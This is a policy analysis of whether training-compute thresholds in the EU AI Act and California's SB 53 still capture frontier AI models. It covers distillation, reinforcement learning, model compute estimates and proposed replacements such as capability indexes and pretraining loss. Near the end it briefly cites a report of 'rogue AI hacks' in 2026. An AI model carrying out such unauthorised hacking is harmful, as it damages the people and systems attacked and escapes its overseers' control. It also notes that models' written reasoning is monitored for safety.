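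The most persuasive support came from the independent experts the Commission appointed to draft the safety chapter of its code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. In a July 2025 statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they explained that they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies and warned that the threshold might soon cover far more than the most advanced models. They suggested that the Commission could update the number, give developers a fast way to contest their classification, explore thresholds based on capabilities or other factors, or announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier. They did not want weak regulation, and also called for the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

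In July 2025 the Commission planned to brief member states on an update that September. It preferred to keep the update separate from its wider simplification of digital law. When it proposed that simplification in November, the technology lobby group CCIA complained that the Commission had missed a chance to raise the "outdated compute threshold" (Euronews, 2025).

An internal note from early 2026 put a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that the note gave low priority to the criteria for designating systemic-risk models. This combination is awkward because the higher the threshold, the more the Commission has to rely on designation to cover capable models below it.

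*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April the Commission still had not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. The threshold was still 10^25 when the Commission gained the power to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models on August 2, 2026.

### The case for leaving 10^25 alone

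Forecasts of hundreds of models exaggerate the burden, because a few companies train most of them. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* puts the number of companies above the threshold at 5 to 15 worldwide. Epoch AI's list is consistent with this, as its 33 models come from 12 developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic trained 19 of those models. The code also reduces the work for a company's lesser models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that releases three models of different sizes together. If the developer shows that the largest is safe and protects the other two similarly, it has little more to do for those two.

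Raising the threshold to 10^26 could also exclude models that the Act was meant to cover. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) observed that 10^25 covered every frontier model of the time. It is unclear whether 10^26 would have. The experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Opus 4 probably used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, but has no figure for the other two.

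On Kumar and Manning's medians for the end of 2026, raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would release 53 models. If three of them matched the most advanced models, the change would remove 50 wrong inclusions and create three misses. By the error-cost formula, it would be worthwhile only if a miss cost less than about 17 times as much as a wrong inclusion. If each wrong inclusion costs a company $1 million, the break-even cost of a miss is about $17 million, which is small compared with the harms the Act is meant to prevent. The Commission could reduce the number of misses through designation, but only if it acted promptly.

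A shortage of staff is a better argument for raising the threshold. The Commission's evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If all 77 models in the forecast for 2026 were on the EU market, there would be fewer than one evaluator for every two models. But the Commission can choose which models to examine first. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for strict enforcement, wants the Commission to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. This would save officials' time without changing the threshold. It would help smaller developers less, because they would still have to obey the law even if nobody checked.

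These arguments support delaying a large increase more than keeping the threshold at 10^25 indefinitely, because the number of older and weaker models above it will keep growing. A smaller increase would avoid much of the risk. A threshold of 3 × 10^25 would have excluded about half of the 25 models for which Epoch AI gives a figure, including the original GPT-4 and both Mistral models. It would still have covered Claude Opus 4, even at the bottom of its estimated compute range.

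## Capable models below the line: the evidence of 2025 and 2026

The case for a higher compute threshold assumes that the most capable models at any given time are the ones trained with the most compute. Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere's non-profit lab, disputed this in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so fixed thresholds would probably miss the risks they were written to catch.

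One of Hooker's examples was Falcon 180B, a large 2023 model that Meta's much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later. By the usual formula, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train and Llama about 7 × 10^23, less than a fifth as many. Llama also scores higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Llama 116.6 and Falcon 111.3, although the margins of error overlap. But neither model was near the frontier or a legal threshold. The example showed that compute was a loose proxy for capability, but not that a law would miss a model that mattered. Better evidence of that came in 2025 and 2026.

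### How a model improves without a bigger training run

The simplest way to build a capable model below the threshold is to train more efficiently. Cleaner text, better model designs and better training recipes let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. Epoch AI's *capabilities index* treats this "software efficiency" as a source of progress separate from compute.

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train a model further after it has learned from text. The model attempts problems, often in mathematics or programming, where a program can check the answer, and the training adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Before this stage, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 were almost equally good at predicting text. Yet GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index, according to a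 Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from such later training and from the move to reasoning models.

In distillation, a large model helps train a smaller one, for instance by writing its training examples or grading its answers. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relays a report that Anthropic finished Claude 3.5 Opus in 2024 but didn't release it, and used it to improve the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for the older Claude 3 Opus and $15 for Sonnet, so a company that can move most of a large model's ability into a small one has little commercial reason to sell the large one.

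Finally, a model can use more computation when it answers a question, by reasoning longer or by producing many answers and choosing among them. OpenAI's o3-pro is o3 with more computation for each answer, and it scores 148.7 on the public index against 146.8 for o3, a small gain that is within the margin of error. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models jumped ahead of other models and then improved two to three times as fast, but it is hard to tell how much of this came from the extra computation in use, because heavier reinforcement learning arrived within the same few months.

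### Which of this computation the laws count

No method of counting operations can correct for efficiency, because a count doesn't measure what the operations achieve. Whether the count covers the other factors depends on the law. A recital of the EU's AI Act includes computation used to improve a model before release, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. California's SB 53 also counts the developer's later modifications, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

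| Computation | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Original training run | Counted | Counted |
| Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning by the developer | Counted if before release | Counted |
| A larger model writing examples for a smaller one | Counted | Not mentioned |
| Training the larger model in the first place | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Answering users' questions | Not counted | Not counted |

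New York's law, as amended, is close to California's. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered a model distilled from a frontier model, if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. Biden's executive order referred to the computing power used to train a model.

A small model can still fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations when more steps are counted, such as generating its training data. Suppose a company trains a large model with 3 × 10^26 operations. The large model, which uses 400 billion parameters for each token, then writes a trillion tokens of examples. At two operations per parameter per token, that takes 8 × 10^23 operations. The company trains a small model with 30 billion parameters on those examples and nine trillion tokens of other text, which takes 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^24 operations. The EU's method gives a total of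 2.6 × 10^24, far below the threshold. Only a law that counted the large model's own training toward the small model's total would change the result, and it would also cover many small models that had learned little from larger ones.

Running a model takes even less computation. A model with 37 billion active parameters performs about 1.5 × 10^15 operations to write 20,000 tokens of reasoning. A thousand attempts at a problem would take 1.5 × 10^18 operations, less than a millionth of 10^25. A regulator could hardly add this to a training total anyway, because nobody knows at release how much computation users will run.

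### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model of December 2024 for anyone to do the sum. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and it learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

DeepSeek also reported about 2.8 million chip-hours of training. To perform 3.3 × 10^24 operations in that time, each chip had to sustain about 3.3 × 10^14 operations a second. That is well within what an H800 can do, so the two figures support each other. If V3 had used all its parameters for every token, the same training would have taken 6 × 10^25 operations, well above the EU's line. It would probably also have produced a better model, so V3's design likely gave up some capability to save compute.

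In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it made from V3 largely by reinforcement learning. If later training took about 20 percent of R1's compute, as the Joint Research Centre's external study noted, the total was about 4.1 × 10^24 operations (3.3 × 10^24 ÷ 0.8). R1 scores 139.3 on the public index, and OpenAI's o1, the best model then on sale, scores 142.3, with overlapping margins of error. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match the most advanced models, and on this evidence R1 came close with less than half the compute set by the EU's threshold.

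Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released six months before R1, used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations and scores 127.7. The EU's presumption covers Llama but not R1, although R1 scores more than 11 points higher and used about a ninth of the compute.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI's case is harder to dismiss as an exception than that of DeepSeek, a follower with limited access to chips. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August, and GPT-5 used less pretraining compute, according to Epoch AI's estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. GPT-4.5 scores 137.2 on the index and GPT-5 scores 150.0. Epoch AI puts that gap at about a year of average progress at the frontier, and OpenAI covered it in less than six months.

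Each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before. At that pace, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. He estimated that such a run would have occupied at least 200,000 of them, and probably more, for about three months. OpenAI also needed chips to serve its users and run experiments, and reinforcement learning was then a more efficient way to improve a model.

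The estimate covers only pretraining, so it doesn't show that GPT-5 is below any legal threshold. The EU and California also count reinforcement learning, which may have used substantial compute, and OpenAI hasn't published a total. But a regulator who had ranked OpenAI's models by pretraining compute would have put the two models in the wrong order.

Both explanations also suggest that the pause in scaling might be temporary. Epoch's researchers expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, and they thought reinforcement learning couldn't keep growing at its 2025 pace for much more than a year. Josh You didn't expect a new training run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027.

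### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

The most direct evidence so far is *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which Anthropic's chief science officer published on December 4, 2026. It gives figures on the company's training progress, in reply to OpenAI's proposal for shared limits based on how well models predict text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including systems that set new performance records, took less than 10^26 operations to train, often considerably less. Outside estimates of Anthropic's compute have usually been too high.

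Kaplan also predicted, according to 凤凰网, that as AI research becomes more productive, a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single run, even if it put no limit on its own pace. This prediction matters more for the law than the figures do. Kaplan expects compute to remain perhaps the most important resource for AI research, though much of it would go into experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, spread over many separate jobs.

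Anthropic didn't say which models were below 10^26. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) says Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning, so the obvious legal objection, that they leave it out, fails. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov, who had earlier estimated the compute of several Claude models, guesses that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were below the line and that the larger Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, were above it.

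Nesov's revision shows how an outside estimate can go wrong. The earlier guess for the Opus 4 series was 3 × 10^26 operations, based on 50,000 H100 chips working with 8-bit numbers. Nesov now thinks 25,000 chips working with 16-bit numbers is more likely. Each chip does about half as many operations a second in the 16-bit format, so the new estimate is about a quarter of the old one, or 7.5 × 10^25. The change in assumptions alone moves the estimate from above the American threshold to below it.

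Anthropic has said that some models that advanced the frontier in 2026 fell below 10^26. California's definition was meant to cover models at the frontier, so it missed these, whichever they were. A review can establish this from the disclosure alone, without any index or estimate.

### A review of 20 leading models

A single company's statement can't show how often a threshold misclassifies models. To measure that, a reviewer needs a list of cases, a way to identify the target group that doesn't rely on compute, and an estimate of each model's compute.

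The table lists the 20 highest-scoring models on the public index up to December 2025. It leaves out o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro, which are o3 and GPT-5 run with more computation, and includes only one version each of Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 count separately because OpenAI released them as new models, though they may share much of their training with GPT-5.

Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek have published the parameter counts and amount of training text for several models. For these models, the low figure comes from the usual formula, and the high figure is double that to allow for later training. Doubling is generous, since R1's later training added only about a quarter to V3's total. The Claude Opus range runs from the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for Opus 4 to Nesov's original guess, and assumes that the three Opus models are similar. The Grok 4 range extends a factor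 of three either side of Epoch's estimate of 5 × 10^26.

| Model | Developer | Index score | Training compute | Over 10^25 | Over 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 154.0 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 152.9 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 152.0 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | 150.3 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
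| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 149.9 | 5 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 | Yes | Unknown |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 147.4 | 1.7 × 10^26 to 1.5 × 10^27 | Yes | Yes |
| o3 | OpenAI | 146.8 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 146.4 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 146.2 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | 145.3 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
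| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba | 145.3 | 4.8 × 10^24 to 9.5 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | 145.1 | 3 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^24 | No | No |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 144.9 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 144.6 | 3.7 × 10^24 to 7.4 × 10^24 | No | No |
| GPT-5 mini | OpenAI | 144.2 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 143.8 | 5 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 | Yes | Unknown |
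| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 143.1 | 5 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 | Yes | Unknown |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | Alibaba | 142.9 | 1.6 × 10^24 to 3.2 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 142.3 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Twelve of the 20 entries are unknown, though partial information is available for some. Alibaba has said that Qwen3-Max has over a trillion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, but not how many parameters it uses for each token. If it uses more than about 46 billion, its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

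Suppose the target group is every model within ten points of the best, which is half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Sixteen of the 20 models qualify. The four-cell table then needs an extra row for each group, for models whose position nobody outside the company can determine.

| | Threshold 10^25 | Threshold 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets covered | 2 | 1 |
| Targets missed | 3 | 3 |
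| Targets, unknown | 11 | 12 |
| Non-targets covered (wrong inclusions) | 2 | 0 |
| Non-targets correctly left out | 1 | 1 |
| Non-targets, unknown | 1 | 3 |
| Missed share | 19 to 88% | 19 to 94% |

The lower end of each missed share assumes that every unknown target is above the threshold, and the upper end assumes that every one is below. For 10^25, the true share is probably near the lower end. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have been training models above 10^25 for years, and if all ten of their unknown targets are above it, the threshold misses three or four of the 16, depending on whether Qwen3-Max is above it too. That assumption is least certain for small models such as GPT-5 mini. For 10^26, there is no similar reason to favour either end.

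### A narrower target and lower estimates

The result depends on how broadly the frontier is defined. The target group shrinks to six if it includes only models within five points of the best: both Gemini 3 models, the three versions of GPT-5, and Claude Opus 4.5. The estimates for closed models may be too high, as Anthropic's disclosure suggests, so a second test keeps the ten-point target but divides the Claude and Grok ranges by four, the same factor as Nesov's correction.

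| | Narrow target, 10^25 | Narrow target, 10^26 | Lower estimates, 10^25 | Lower estimates, 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets covered | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Targets missed | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Targets, unknown | 5 | 6 | 11 | 12 |
| Wrong inclusions | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Correctly left out | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Non-targets, unknown | 7 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Missed share | 0 to 83% | 0 to 100% | 19 to 88% | 25 to 100% |

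With the narrow target, the 10^25 threshold has no certain misses. The three Chinese models it missed before were all between eight and ten points behind Gemini 3 Pro, so whether they count as misses depends on a judgement about how close a model must be to fall within the target. The AI Act's test is whether a model matches the most advanced ones, which favours the narrow target. A law about catastrophic risk would need a target defined by what a model can do, and R1's successors might well fall within it.

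The lower estimates don't change the 10^25 column, because the Opus models stay above that threshold even at a quarter of the original figure. With these estimates, the 10^26 threshold misses Claude Opus 4.5, and no model certainly exceeds it. Dividing Grok 4's figure by four is the least certain step, since Anthropic's statement doesn't cover xAI. Transformer reported that outside estimates for xAI's largest run had already ranged from about 10^26 to 10^27.

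Lowering the threshold enough to remove the certain misses would also bring in much weaker models. A threshold of 3.5 × 10^24 operations would cover DeepSeek-V3.2, but it would also cover Llama 3 70B, an April 2024 model that took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations to train and scores 119.1, about 25 points below DeepSeek-V3.2.

### What these counts can establish

The review supports two findings fairly well. First, some models within ten points of the best are below 10^25, according to figures their developers have published. Second, a reviewer can't determine from the public evidence whether 10^26 covers most of the leading models or hardly any.

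A list of leading models can't show what share of the models above either threshold is wrongly included, because it leaves out the weak ones. Llama 3.1 405B is one of these, and GPT-4.5, which is no longer considered advanced, may be another. A proper sample would include every model above each threshold, whatever its score.

The index is also an imperfect measure of the target group. Its margins of error are often three points or more, enough to move several models across the ten-point boundary. Epoch AI cautions that the recent acceleration on the index is concentrated in mathematics and programming, where programs can check answers and developers train hardest. A model could score well in those areas and be mediocre at the tasks that worry regulators, or the reverse. Comparing every model with the best of December 2025 also treats some former leaders as laggards. Claude Opus 4 was less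 than four points behind o3 when Opus 4 was released in May, so a reviewer who judged models at release would put it inside even the narrow target group.

The list is also a year old. 凤凰网 reports that the leading public models of late 2026 on Anthropic's internal index are Claude Fable 5.2 at 179.4, Claude Opus 5.5 at 177.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra at 176.4. Those scores use many private tests and are not comparable with Epoch AI's public scores. The developers have not published the compute for any of the three models.

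Regulators could fill most of the gaps by asking, but publishing the answers would be harder. In 2026, the research organisation METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason, that the details could help its competitors, would also apply to exact compute figures. A reviewer could publish the completed four cells and keep the individual figures confidential.

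### The advice to raise the EU's line, a year later

In October 2025 Erben and colleagues advised the Commission to raise the threshold to 10^26 to single out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Of the 20 leading models on the list, that threshold would certainly have covered one and certainly missed four. To reach ten, it would have to cover at least nine of the other 15, whose status is unknown. Kumar and Manning's earlier forecast suggested a lower total, with a median of only seven models above 10^26 by the end of 2025, counting all models and not just the leading ones.

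On the lower estimates, the increase would have exempted three models whose position is known: Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which are outside the ten-point target group, and Opus 4.5, which is inside it. The change would remove two wrong inclusions and create one miss, so it would be worthwhile only if a miss were less than twice as bad as a wrong inclusion. Three models are a tiny sample, and a full count would include many older models that the increase would rightly exempt. But the harms the Act is meant to prevent are surely more than twice as bad as a set of unneeded safety reports.

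Erben and colleagues had warned that their scheme would fail if cheap further training replaced larger runs, though they saw no sign of this across the industry. By the end of 2026, GPT-5, the Claude models below 10^26 and Kaplan's prediction were all signs of it. They had also asked for a review twice a year, and one in early 2026 could have caught the change.

The advice has a fair defence, since large training runs may be coming back, as Epoch's researchers expected. Nesov guesses that the model whose training Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations, so the most capable models might again be well above 10^26. Even so, more efficient models close behind them would stay below it. On Nesov's figures, Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and the methods of late 2026 are about three times as efficient, so a new model could match it with 10^26.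 A threshold of 10^26 might then catch the most capable models but miss close rivals. The Commission would have to find those rivals by designation, which it gave low priority in early 2026.

Anthropic has reached the opposite conclusion to Erben and colleagues. 凤凰网 reports that the company has called since June 2026 for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. Anthropic has some interest in this, since it would bear the duties either way and its competitors might not. Still, of the two thresholds, only 10^25 covers the Opus models under every estimate above. The FRONTIER Act allows officials only to raise the threshold, so an official who agreed with Anthropic could not lower it.

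### Covering developers instead of models

A law may still apply to a company whose model falls below the law's threshold. Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer by training a single model with more than 10^26 operations. The definition covers anyone who has trained such a model, so a company seems to keep the status even if it later trains only smaller ones. A large developer would then still have to follow a safety plan.

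Fifteen of the 20 models on the list come from four American companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. If each of the four has trained at least one model above 10^26, which is likely but not public in every case, California's law covers the makers of 12 of the 16 targets, regardless of how much compute each model used. The law would then miss 25 percent of the targets when a reviewer counts by developer, compared with somewhere between 19 and 94 percent when counting by model. Distillation also weakens a threshold less when the reviewer counts by developer, because a company that trains a large teacher model is a frontier developer even if it sells only the smaller models distilled from it.

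Covering the company is less useful than covering the model, however. Suppose a large developer trains one model with 2 × 10^26 operations and then three better ones with 6 × 10^25 each. It has to publish a report only on the first. It still needs a safety plan, but SB 53 requires that plan to apply only to the developer's frontier models, and the three better models don't legally count as frontier models. The company may choose to apply the plan to them anyway, and probably will if it cares about its reputation. If it doesn't, the plan could cover only an obsolete model.

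The law can also miss what a well-known developer's models do. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 didn't cover a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers its narrowness a mistake. Recommendations that Governor Newsom released on November 18 would go further by having the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). An outdated definition of "frontier developer" does less harm when duties depend less on it.

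This reply hardly works in the EU, because the heavier duties apply to each systemic-risk model. A company with one model above 10^25 FLOP has no extra duties for a more capable model below that threshold unless the Commission designates that model.

The reply also doesn't help anywhere when a company never crosses the line. The four targets from outside the American group were made by Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek, and three of them are certainly far below 10^26. If Kaplan is right, a new American company could join them at the frontier without ever counting as a frontier developer. It could do so deliberately by stopping each training run at 9 × 10^25. Reviewers would normally look for such avoidance by counting cases on each side of the threshold, but they would need the developers' own records to tell a run of 9 × 10^25 from one of 1.1 × 10^26.

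## Measures proposed to replace or supplement training compute

If developers can train frontier models with fewer than 10^26 operations, a reviewer may conclude that the law should measure something else. Candidates include test scores, a measure of how well a model predicts text, the size of the developer and the number of users. A replacement has to serve the law's purpose better than compute does. Developers also need to know early which duties will apply to them, and officials must be able to check the measurement and catch attempts to manipulate it.

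### A capability score from four tests

The EU's AI Act defines its target by capability, so the most direct proxy is a score on capability tests. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren designed such a score for the Joint Research Centre in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Their worked example combines four benchmarks (standard sets of tasks): MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), GPQA-diamond (science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour), the hardest level of MATH (mathematics problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

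They ran 33 models on these benchmarks and chose the weights by principal component analysis. The method puts the results of each benchmark on a common scale, by subtracting the average and dividing by the spread, and then finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most. In the example that sum accounted for 69 percent of the variation in the results:

Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

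Each result enters the score as a fraction. GPT-4o got 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902, which gives a score of about 0.99 with unrounded weights. The regulator chooses a reference model and covers every model that scores at least as high. With GPT-4o as the reference, the score and the EU's compute threshold classify three of four models whose compute is fairly well known differently.

| Model | Training compute | Score | Over 10^25 | At or above GPT-4o |
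|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.83 | No | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.11 | No | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.52 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | −0.33 | No | No |

The score reflects DeepSeek's efficiency, but someone still has to choose the threshold. Nine of the 33 models score at least as high as GPT-4o, and only two match OpenAI's o1-preview. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o only as an illustration and thought that by July 2025 o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more realistic reference model. They recommend updating the benchmarks and the reference model every six months.

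The ranking didn't depend much on which benchmarks they used. Leaving out any one of the four reversed the order of only about one pair of models in 25. But the ranking depended heavily on running the tests properly. DeepSeek-R1, which was close to the best model on sale when it came out, scored −2.66, below the far weaker Llama 2 7B, because it kept running out of tokens before it answered. Llama 2 7B appeared to solve 73 percent of the hardest mathematics problems, against 48 percent for GPT-4o, which is hardly believable. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe the exercise as a proof of concept with many known failures.

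A developer could deliberately produce a failure like R1's to avoid the law. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid training on the test questions, specify how to run each test, and use the regulator's own result if it was substantially higher than the developer's. They also expect reputation to discourage cheating, since a low score makes a product look bad. This deterrent is weaker for a company that can advertise its results on other tests or that keeps its best model for internal use.

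A capability score also comes too late to trigger duties that should apply during training, such as protecting the model from theft, because nobody can run the tests until the model exists.

### One scale for hundreds of tests

Principal component analysis needs a result for every model on every benchmark, or a guess at the missing ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this with item response theory, a method developed for human examinations. According to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the method places models and benchmarks on the same scale, so that a score needs only some of the tests. In its usual form, each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which is how sharply results rise with capability:

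Expected result = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Suppose an easy benchmark has difficulty 1, a hard one has difficulty 3, and both have slope 1. A model with capability 2 should get 73 percent on the easy benchmark and 27 percent on the hard one. Another model gets 50 percent on the hard benchmark and never takes the easy one. Its capability must be 3, so the two models can be compared even though they took different tests. In practice, a computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit the known results. Epoch AI then rescales the capabilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

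This kind of index suits a legal threshold better than a fixed set of four tests, because when models master the old benchmarks, a regulator can add harder ones without starting a new scale. But a law would have to specify whose index it uses. Anthropic's internal scores, based mostly on private tests, aren't comparable with the public ones because too few tests link the two sets of data, according to notes on Epoch AI. Private tests are harder to train for, but outsiders can't check them.

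Capability estimates can also have much wider margins of error than the few points on Epoch AI's index. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an example from METR, which rates models by how long the hardest tasks they can complete would take a human programmer. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. The range was this wide because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set.

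This uncertainty matters less than it seems for a law that covers models above a threshold. Claude Opus 4.6 would exceed a three-hour threshold even at the bottom of the range. The uncertainty is a bigger problem when a developer has to show that a model is too weak to be dangerous. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes this problem.

### Unequal steps and untested dangers

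Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps. One degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature, but nobody can show that going from 130 to 140 on an index is the same improvement as going from 140 to 150. The spacing comes from the statistical model that the index's designers chose.

This objection does not apply to a fixed threshold, which depends only on the order of the scores. If a regulator stretches the scale, a model above the threshold stays above it. But a rule that covers every model within ten points of the best depends on the spacing between scores. Suppose three models score 130, 140 and 150. A different scale with the same order might put them at 130, 137 and 150, and the middle model would no longer qualify. The objection also applies to any sum of test results, since the weights determine how much a higher mathematics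 score makes up for a lower programming score. Reviewers who use an index would do well to check whether their result holds under another reasonable way of combining the tests.

A general score may also be the wrong measure for a law about catastrophic risk. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, points out that a model behind the frontier could still help with a nuclear attack or a cyberattack, and that general tests often don't measure this ability. Vanschoren proposes adding safety benchmarks for harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Tests for cyberattacks are fairly mature, while those for manipulation are at an early stage.

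Vanschoren would limit the cost by running the more rigorous tests only on models that pass a capability threshold or that a company intends for high-risk uses. This partly undoes the proposal's advantage, because a model that is weak overall but has one dangerous skill, if sold for ordinary purposes, would not undergo the tests that could reveal that skill.

### Pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare models and set shared limits using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before later training turns it into an assistant:

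Loss = −average of ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

OpenAI measures loss, where lower is better, on internal code that it keeps out of the training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, equivalent to giving the correct token a 37 percent probability each time. GPT-4 reached about 0.91. At about 0.76, or 47 percent, a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Developers would agree not to go below a given loss until they could understand and monitor models well enough, for instance by finding a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. Pachocki named no first limit and no date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

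The proposal was for voluntary limits, but a reviewer could also consider using loss in a statute. One clear advantage over compute is that loss falls when data or algorithms improve, even if the number of operations stays the same. Developers can also forecast loss from smaller training runs and monitor it during a large one, so they would know they were approaching a limit much earlier than with a test score.

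Comparing loss between companies is harder because loss is an average per token, and companies split text into tokens differently. If two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 800, but one company splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900, the reported losses are 0.80 and 0.89. According to Mowshowitz, Microsoft could report a comparable loss of 0.819 for MAI-2 only because it had access to OpenAI's test data and used the same tokens. Measuring loss per byte of text would remove the effect of different tokens.

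Even then, models with equal losses might not have equal abilities. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, found that the training data determine how loss on one set of text translates into loss on other sets and on practical tasks, while model size and even large differences in design matter little. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. This would put every company's loss on the same scale, but a model trained on unusual data might be more capable than others with the same loss.

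### Kaplan's reply

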